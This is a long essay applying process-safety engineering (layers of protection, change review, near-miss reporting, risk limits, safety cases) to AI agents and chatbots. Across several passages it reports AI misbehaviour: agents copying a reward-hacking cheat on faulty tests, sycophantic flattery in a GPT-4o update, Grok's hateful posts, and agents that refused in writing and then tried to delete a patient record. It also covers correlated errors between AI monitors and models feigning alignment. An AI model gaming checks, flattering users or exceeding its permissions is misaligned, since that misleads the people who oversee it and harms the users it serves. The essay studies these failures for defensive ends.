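|---|---|
| AI software on the vehicle detects abnormal behaviour and stops it | 0.1 |
| An operator takes over remotely | 0.1 |
| A second AI system, using laser sensors, avoids the obstacle | 0.01 |
| An operator presses a hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 |

Multiplying everything gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ a year, a tenth of the target, but this assumes that the layers are independent. Chambers concludes that engineers cannot assume this, because the software that detects abnormal behaviour may share the main system's weaknesses if both learned from similar data.

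Suppose that, in addition to their separate failures, both AI layers fail 1 per cent of the time from a single cause, such as a new type of shelving that appeared in neither system's training data. The chance that both fail would rise from 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. Suppose also that the remote operator must press the emergency button. An operator who is looking elsewhere would fail at both tasks, so the two human layers count as one.

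| Assumption | Both AI layers fail | Both human layers fail | Collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers are independent | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ |
| A shared cause defeats both AI layers 1 per cent of the time | 0.011 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The human layers also depend on the same operator | 0.011 | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The shared cause alone raises the collision rate slightly above the target. Adding the shared operator makes collisions 110 times as frequent as originally calculated and 11 times as frequent as the target allows. A company with 1,000 such vehicles would expect a collision every nine years instead of every 1,000 years.

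A third AI layer would hardly help if the same cause could defeat it. Even if its own failure probability were 0.01, the chance that all three failed would still be about 0.01, because the shared cause sets a lower limit. The company would gain more by having someone on the factory floor press the button, because that person could see the vehicle directly and would not be busy with the remote controls.

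The figure of 0.01 for the second AI system may also be too low. In the petrol depot example, Chambers allows no better than 0.1 for an alarm that does not conform to the process industry's standard for protection systems, and an AI system would have difficulty conforming to such a standard. At 0.1, the vehicle would only just meet its target even if all four layers were independent.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

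The 1 per cent in this example is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for factory vehicles, but several groups have measured how far language models share their errors. The results are relevant to companies that use one model to check another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in one dataset, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. In a larger dataset with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

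If one model checks another, a shared wrong answer is worse than two different wrong answers, because a disagreement would at least alert someone. But these percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. They do not measure how often both models are wrong, which a LOPA also needs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so a high rate of agreement says little by itself. Their measure takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

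κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a value of 1 means they always agree. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, although Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers.

They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. One judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller related model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a competing model's, although the competing model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 per cent to 41 per cent. The bias remained after they adjusted for differences in accuracy.

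An obvious remedy is to use a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this in November 2026 on 15 open-weight models from five families. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both accept

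p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the ordinary LOPA multiplication, and the second corrects for shared errors. If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5 per cent of false claims. The share rises to 2.2 per cent with a correlation of 0.26 and 2.9 per cent with a correlation of 0.36.

Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across families, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 per cent for pairs within a family to 8.9 per cent for pairs across families. With another method of reading the verdict, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Part of the reason is that two families contained one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett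 and colleagues left them out, pairing models from different families still lowered the share by at most about one percentage point. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a company would do better to test the pair it plans to use than to rely on the models coming from different families.

The formula also gives a rough check on the vehicle example. If the two AI layers had a correlation of 0.26, both would fail with probability about 0.009, close to the 0.011 from the assumed shared cause. Judging claims is a very different task from avoiding shelves, so this shows only that the assumption was not extreme.

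Adding more checkers has a similar limit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two separate votes.

Even a checker of a different type can repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared recent language models with two "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The language models repeated 96 per cent of one decision model's most confident errors, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, they repeated 87 per cent, compared with an expected 48 per cent. Some of these "errors" may reflect a different marking convention from that of the human raters. The second decision model was also built from a language model, so it differed less from the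 language models than it appeared to.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Developers also combine several techniques for training or designing AI systems to behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that if ten techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

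No one has the data to measure the correlation, so Dung and Mai reasoned about seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- The technique costs so much that developers do not use it.
- AI abilities grow too far, or too suddenly, for it to keep up.
- A model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Several AI systems work together against their supervisors.
- Training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.
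- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Training that works in familiar situations has dangerous effects in new ones.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
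| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person decides who is right | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust a model's internal representation of, say, honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then train better systems on the results | 2 |

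Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take few resources to use with current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Combining them therefore adds less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous behaviour in new situations. That weakness affects every technique on the list except Scientist AI.

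These counts are the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. For instance, they discuss deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, but their table lists neither as a weakness of the technique. Two techniques that share a weakness also need not always fail together, since one may cope with a mild case that defeats the other.

Such techniques are also difficult to treat as layers because most of them shape the same model before anyone uses it. In LOPA terms, they mainly make the initiating event rarer, as better navigation software would on the factory vehicle. A layer has to respond after the model has gone wrong, so a developer who counts three training methods as three layers is probably counting the same protection more than once.

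### Layers that share less

A more promising approach is to make the layers work in different ways. Before Buncefield, according to Chambers, fuel depots relied on operators both to fill the tanks and to prevent overflows. Afterwards, they added an electromechanical device as the last layer. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how the ATLAS particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory, has a safety system that is separate from its routine controls and can override them.

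In Chambers's second scenario for the factory vehicle, a person steps into its path. The two AI layers are the same, but conventional laser scanners that force a stop (failure probability 0.01) and a fence (0.1) replace the human layers. The calculated frequency is 10⁻⁷ a year, against a target of 10⁻⁶. With the same 1 per cent shared cause, it rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just above the target, but there is no shared operator to raise it further.

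Hardware layers can still share weaknesses. The scanners and the second AI system both use lasers, so dust in the air might affect both. The fence may not be a separate layer. If people step into the vehicle's path 0.1 times a year with the fence already in place, counting the fence again makes the result look ten times better than it is. The same maintenance team probably looks after all the equipment, and a budget cut could affect every layer, as at Bhopal.

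An ordinary program can do a similar job for the email agent. Suppose the agent prepares to close the wrong customer's account 12 times a year, and a second language model checks each closure and misses one error in ten. That leaves 1.2 wrong closures a year. If the supervisor also checks each closure and misses one error in ten, the number should fall to 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years.

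But suppose the supervisor's screen shows only the agent's summary, "Maria Lopez has asked to close her account." The summary looks right whichever Maria Lopez the agent has chosen, so the supervisor approves nearly all the errors and the rate stays close to 1.2 a year. An operator who relies on the control system's own sensor has the same problem. The supervisor needs to see the original email next to the record that the agent is about to close.

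The retailer could also have a program compare the sender's email address with the address in that record. The program does not interpret names or sentences, so it cannot confuse the two customers in the way a language model might. However, if the agent can change the addresses in the database, an earlier mistake by the agent could make the program approve the wrong closure or block the right one. To keep the layers separate, the retailer would have to give the program its own copy of the addresses, which the agent cannot edit.

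## Change, drift and near misses

When engineers calculate how well several safeguards work together, the result holds only while the plant stays the same. But people replace parts, alter recipes and find quicker ways of working. Process companies therefore review modifications before making them, a practice called *management of change*. They also collect reports of near misses, which can reveal changes that nobody reviewed.

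### The bypass at Flixborough

The Nypro plant at Flixborough made an ingredient of nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed under pressure through six large reactors, each slightly lower than the one before. On 27 March 1974 the staff found a crack in reactor 5. Managers met the next day and decided to remove reactor 5 and connect reactors 4 and 6 with a temporary pipe, although nobody knew what had caused the crack.

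The openings on the reactors were 28 inches wide, but the works had no pipe of that size. The staff used 20-inch pipe instead, with a bend to allow for the difference in height, flexible joints called bellows at each end, and scaffolding underneath. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. At working pressure, the liquid pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, and nobody calculated whether the assembly could withstand it. The post of works engineer had been vacant since January, and the engineering department had no professionally qualified engineer.

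The bypass pipe held for two months, then ruptured during a start-up on 1 June 1974. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, according to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*. A fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture. Even if it did, nobody had shown that the bypass was strong enough for ordinary operation.

The crack may also have come from a change that nobody reviewed. Mundy explains in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that staff had dealt with an earlier leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the reactor. An additive had made the water rich in nitrates, which can crack steel under stress. Mundy thinks a review might have needed both a chemist and a corrosion specialist to notice the danger.

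### What a change review asks

The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lists five matters that an employer must consider before a change. They apply fairly easily to the furniture retailer when it wants a new model for its email agent:

| Matter | The bypass at Flixborough | A new model for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Can a bent pipe between two bellows take the pressure? | What evidence is there that the model can do this job? |
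| Effect on safety | What happens if the pipe fails? | Which errors might become more common? |
| Operating procedures | Does the start-up procedure still suit the plant? | Do the supervisor's instructions still work? |
| Time period | When will a proper reactor replace the pipe? | When does the trial end? |
| Authorisation | Which qualified engineer must approve it? | Who can refuse the new model? |

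The employer must then update the plant's documents and train the people whose work will change. If the modification is large enough to alter the plant's safety information, a pre-startup review also checks that the equipment matches the design.

Under OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, a checklist may be enough for a change whose effects are minor and well understood, while a complex change may need a full hazard study. OSHA also advises a time limit for temporary changes, which otherwise tend to become permanent. If the retailer raises its check's threshold from 20 records to 100 during the carrier strike, the program could restore the old threshold automatically after a week.

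Mundy warns that a slow review can delay safety improvements or lead people to bypass the process. Some companies therefore have a shorter procedure for emergencies, followed by a full review as soon as possible. This works only if someone competent to approve the change is available whenever the plant is running, including at night.

### Like-for-like replacement

The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". A fitter can replace a worn gasket with another of the same size, material and pressure rating without a review. The exemption is safe only if the specification is complete. If it gives the size of the gasket but not the material, someone could, without a review, fit a rubber one in a line carrying a solvent that dissolves rubber.

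OSHA's guidance counts "computer program revisions" as changes. But nobody can show that a new language model satisfies its specification, since none covers most of its behaviour. The retailer would have to decide which updates count as like for like:

| Update | Like for like? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier moves the same model to an identical server | Usually | The weights and settings stay the same |
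| The supplier puts a newer model behind the same name | No | It may respond differently to any email |
| The supervisor adds a sentence to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every email | No | The sentence may affect cases she did not have in mind |
| Customers place new orders, which appear in the database | Yes | The design intent covers this |
| The retailer adds a competitor's customer list to the database | No | More customers will share a name |

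Even the first row needs a quick test, since routing and compiler faults have degraded Anthropic's models without any change to their weights.

The retailer could treat a newer model as equivalent if it passed a fixed test, but the test has to be large. Suppose the old model changes the wrong record once in 1,000 emails and the new one three times. In a test on 1,000 emails, the new model would average three such errors, but about one time in five it would make at most one and look as good as the old model. With 10,000 emails, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, and the difference would be hard to miss. A program can compare the commands the two models issue, so that the staff read only the emails for which the commands differ.

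The retailer can do this only if it knows about the update, so it should ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and for notice before that version changes.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

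OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery under control.

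OpenAI reviewed the finished model before releasing it. The model did well on the standard tests, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

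The second matter in the US rule, the effect on safety, is the most likely to have caught the problem. People often reward agreement, so a reviewer who asked what might get worse when users' ratings influence training would have had good reason to suggest flattery. The trial with users could not replace that question because it also relied partly on their ratings, and so shared a weakness with the training, as two safeguards do when they rely on the same sensor. Authorisation could have been a second chance to stop the update if the expert testers had been able to block it. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when other measurements look good.

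### Old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI, which blamed a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before. The update changed code that ran before the language model received a post, and unintentionally added a set of obsolete instructions. It did not change the model itself.

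A copy of the full statement, *Update on where has @grok been & what happened* (2025), lists eleven of these instructions. xAI's engineers experimented with them and traced the behaviour to three, which told Grok not to worry about offending people who are "politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human. When a post was hateful, Grok matched its tone. The company disabled the bot after about 16 hours.

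According to the statement, xAI normally tests the model together with its system prompt before a release. The statement does not explain why these tests missed the update. Perhaps nobody thought of a change to the surrounding code as a change to Grok. If so, the mistake came before the five questions, when someone had to recognise that a review was necessary. The pre-startup review could still have caught it. A program that compared the complete text sent to the model with the approved version would have found the extra lines immediately, without anyone having to judge what they might do.

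This analysis depends on xAI's account, which outsiders can only partly check. The programmer Simon Willison noted that one of the three instructions was missing from xAI's published history of system prompts. That is compatible with the company's explanation, because the text came from another part of the code, but it also shows that the published prompts were incomplete. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI had also recently made a deliberate change, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Two changes so close together make it harder to tell what each one did.

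When Grok began making false claims about crimes against white South Africans in May 2025, xAI said an employee had evaded its code review, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Better review questions would not have stopped an employee who skipped the review. The company needed software that prevented anyone from installing an unapproved prompt.

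### Normalization of deviance

A change review starts when someone proposes a change, but practice can also shift without a proposal, as people get used to a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the two rubber rings meant to seal it. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but engineers had found some after the second shuttle flight in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and kept flying. When they found more damage after later flights, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

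The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 12 °C, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers' advice conflicted with earlier decisions to accept the risk, which they had helped to make.

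Vaughan concluded that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules. They reported the damage, analysed it and approved each flight through the proper channels, so their decisions were not violations in the sense used for operator error. The pressure to keep production going, which Rasmussen also described, affected what seemed reasonable to them. Critics reply that this account is too kind to managers who overruled their own engineers on the evening before the accident. But it explains why NASA was still flying shuttles with that joint by then, which the conduct of a few managers in one meeting cannot explain.

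The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but by the rule of three, that record is consistent with a loss rate as high as 3/24, or one flight in eight. None of those launches had taken place in such cold weather.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Groups of AI agents can also come to treat a forbidden practice as acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told the agents to report problems they could not solve and forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

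These results from several of the experiments are all for the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No one else's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
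| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

The strongest likeness to Challenger is that a departure from the rules became normal once the system had accepted it, and warnings then lost most of their effect. In their written reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given one sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. This is a good reason to review even one-line changes to a system prompt.

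The two cases differ in other ways. The shuttle's engineers thought they were following the rules and lowered their standard over several years. The agents broke an explicit rule after seeing one example, which is closer to copying a colleague's violation. Honest code could not pass, so the example also gave the agents a method to try, and this may be why many copied the cheat even when it had been rejected.

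The agents' habit was also less lasting than NASA's. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. At NASA, the accepted level of damage was part of the official record and would have remained after any engineer left. The agents' behaviour also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

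Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The retailer's agents could need a similar precaution if they share notes. If one agent recorded that it had avoided the 20-record check by sending 60 separate commands, and the notes marked the task as successful, the others might copy the method.

An agent's behavior can also drift within a single task. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Some refused in writing, then read the file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. The study used only four tasks, and its models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents do this. A change review could not catch this kind of drift, because nothing in the system had changed.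 Removing the agent's permission to alter the file would prevent the deletion.

### Counting near misses

Near misses reveal weaknesses before those weaknesses cause harm, and they should be much more common than accidents. If the float switch on the propane vessel fails one time in 50 when the level gauge sticks, the plant will average 49 near misses for every overfill. Each near miss is a chance to repair the gauge or find out why it sticks.

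Published figures do not show the true ratio of near misses to serious events. In 2024, US refineries reported 90 process safety events in the most serious category and 234 in the next, according to API, the American oil industry's main trade body. That is 2.6 lesser events for each serious one, but both categories consist mainly of actual releases, and API's annual survey does not collect figures for near misses.

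Companies' own records suggest that staff report few near misses. According to Process Improvement Institute's *Get Near Misses Reported*, most of the more than 400 chemical companies the consultancy deals with hear of one near miss or fewer for every accident, while some hear of 20 or more. A gap this large probably has more to do with whether people feel safe reporting, though simple processes do produce fewer near misses because fewer things have to go wrong before someone gets hurt. A company that hears of fewer near misses this year cannot tell from the number alone whether its plant has improved or its staff are reporting less.

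After investigating a near miss under the US rule, an employer must discuss the findings with the staff affected and keep the report for five years. OSHA advises investigators to look for facts rather than someone to blame. The rule does not require the employer to tell other companies.

### Confidential reports in aviation

A crash in December 1974 showed U.S. airlines the danger of keeping near misses private. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

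The FAA set up a national aviation safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The system has received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

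The FAA also offers limited immunity to encourage pilots to report honest mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation another way. To avoid excusing recklessness, the protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, as well as pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

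Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how often a mistake happens. A sudden rise in reports about one airport may mean that its procedures have become confusing, or only that someone has encouraged pilots to file them. The reports are most useful for finding problems, which investigators can then measure in other ways.

### What AI developers have to report

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. Similar duties for high-risk systems depend on rules that the EU has postponed. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss has none of these results, so the duty does not cover it.

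California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm, but it can also cover a near miss in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks. The state keeps individual incident reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

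Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI or xAI to publish their accounts of the problems with GPT-4o and Grok. Both did so voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its accounts of degraded answers, but users had already noticed the problem in each case. In 2026, AI developers also disclosed some near misses from inside the companies, in which agents had left their test environments. Voluntary accounts can be detailed and useful, but a company can choose which incidents to describe.

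AI has no established counterpart to NASA's scheme, in which an independent body collects reports from across an industry and protects the people who make them. A supplier could start by collecting reports from its own customers. Suppose that about once a year at each of 1,000 retailers, the email agent closes the wrong customer's account because two customers have the same name, and the staff restore it from the backup. Each retailer sees one odd mistake that did no lasting harm, but if they all report it, the supplier sees almost three a day.

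## Acceptable risk, safety cases and whether the methods transfer

A supplier that learns its email agents close the wrong account almost three times a day still has to decide whether that is too many. Process companies make the same decision about every hazard they cannot remove. They compare the remaining risk with a limit, and at the most dangerous sites they must also explain in writing why they believe the plant is safe enough. AI developers have begun to publish similar explanations, but most describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers.

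### The risk matrix

A *risk matrix* is a grid that combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that companies with hundreds of risks to compare usually round each probability to a factor of ten. A simple matrix, with invented entries and probabilities per year, might look like this:

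| Worst outcome | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone needs first aid | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reduce |
| Someone is disabled | Accept | Accept | Reduce | Stop |
| Someone dies | Accept | Reduce | Stop | Stop |
| Many people die | Reduce | Stop | Stop | Stop |

"Reduce" means the company may carry on for a while as it arranges improvements. According to the MIRI essay, the highest risk that American oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. That is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash.

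Engineers assess the risk from each hazard without its safeguards, called the *inherent risk*, and with them, called the *residual risk*. The reactor in the earlier examples would lose its cooling about once every two years without a backup and once in 40 years with one. The backup makes the failure about 20 times less frequent, but the company still has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable.

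### Limits for workers and the public

Britain has published figures for this decision. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands according to one person's chance of dying in a year:

| Person at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

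The limit for the public is stricter because other people impose the risk on them. Between the two limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonable. For a single accident that could kill 50 or more people, HSE proposed an upper limit of once in 5,000 years. It based this limit on the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

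Risks in most industries are far below the upper limits. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, compared with 1 in 389,000 service workers. HSE calls its risk thresholds guidelines, and public concern can override them. Gas killed only about one person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks because their tenants had little control over the risk.

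Companies widely use these figures to set their own targets. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise this practice in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. One possible mistake is to compare each hazard with the limit separately. A worker who faces ten hazards, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing him, has a total risk of about 1 in 500.

A product with very many users raises a similar problem. If a chatbot exposed each of 800 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, it would kill about 800 people a year, even though each person's risk would be at the "broadly acceptable" limit. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable at this scale. They also note that people hold some technologies to stricter standards than others. By one estimate, the tolerable risk of death from a self-driving car is a hundredth of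 that from a human driver.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The definition comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

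In the reactor example, suppose half of all cooling failures end in an explosion that kills the operator on duty, and five operators share the job equally. Each operator's risk of being killed is 0.025 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0025 a year, or 1 in 400, which is unacceptable. An independent shutdown system that fails one time in 100 would reduce this to 1 in 40,000. That is between the two limits, so the company must consider whether it can reasonably do more.

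With the shutdown system, the company can expect one death in 8,000 years, or 0.0025 deaths over 20 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Removing the remaining risk would therefore be worth about £4,000. The same guidance mentions a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit before they became grossly disproportionate. On these figures, the company would have to adopt a £4,000 measure but not a £100,000 one, and anything between £4,000 and £41,000 would be a matter of judgement. Counting damage to the plant would raise these amounts.

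Companies seldom need such a calculation, because HSE normally accepts established good practice. A new technology may have no established practice of its own, in which case the company must follow existing practice as far as it applies and work out the rest from first principles. The withdrawn guidance gives two questions for this, which would also suit the furniture retailer: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

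### A safety case for the email agent

A *safety case* has three parts: a claim about a system, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose the retailer erases closed accounts only after 30 days. The retailer claims that, with the current version of the model, the agent's mistakes will erase the wrong customer's account less than once in 50 years. It argues that this would take three things together:

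| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to close a wrong account 12 times a year | Staff compared a year of closures with the original emails | Next year's emails may be different |
| The program that compares email addresses misses fewer than 1 in 100 of these | 300 trials without a failure | A mother and daughter, both called Maria Lopez, may share an email address |
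| Nobody reacts to the warning email within 30 days in 1 case in 10 | Complaints after earlier mistakes | Customers who never noticed did not complain |

Multiplying the figures gives 12 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.012 a year, or about once every 83 years, which leaves some room for error. But the shared address could defeat two safeguards at once. The program would approve the closure, and the mother might read the warning and assume it was about the account she had asked to close.

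Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts *defeaters*. In their method, the people who write the case must refute each defeater or openly accept it as residual risk. They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers of safety cases, and the review of the Nimrod crash found this fault. They also separate a measurement, such as "300 trials without a failure", from the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. A failure rate below 1 in 100 follows from that measurement only if the trials resemble the mistakes that the agent actually makes.

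An argument from design is usually stronger than one from probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because its core does not contain enough of the right material. Similarly, if nothing in the retailer's system could erase an account without a member of staff, the retailer would not need to estimate how often the agent erased one by itself.

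### How AI developers state residual risk

Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It concluded that the risk of misalignment contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic published its first full risk report under a new version of its safety policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI that automates research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

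The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. Its section on misalignment is structured like a safety case, with eight numbered claims, the evidence for them and their limitations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

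Such words can be read as very different probabilities. One of the eight claims is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Reading these as 5 and 60 per cent gives a 2 per cent chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would not prevent a catastrophe, while reading them as 0.5 and 80 per cent gives 0.1 per cent, a twentieth as much. Anthropic may have meant something lower than either.

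The August report also disclosed that a safeguard had not been working. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters were missing from these contractor chats for 11 months, and Anthropic revised its February verdict. For those chats, the filters' probability of failure on demand was 100 per cent. Publishing such a finding gives outsiders a reason to take the company's other statements seriously, but the case also shows how long a hidden failure can last.

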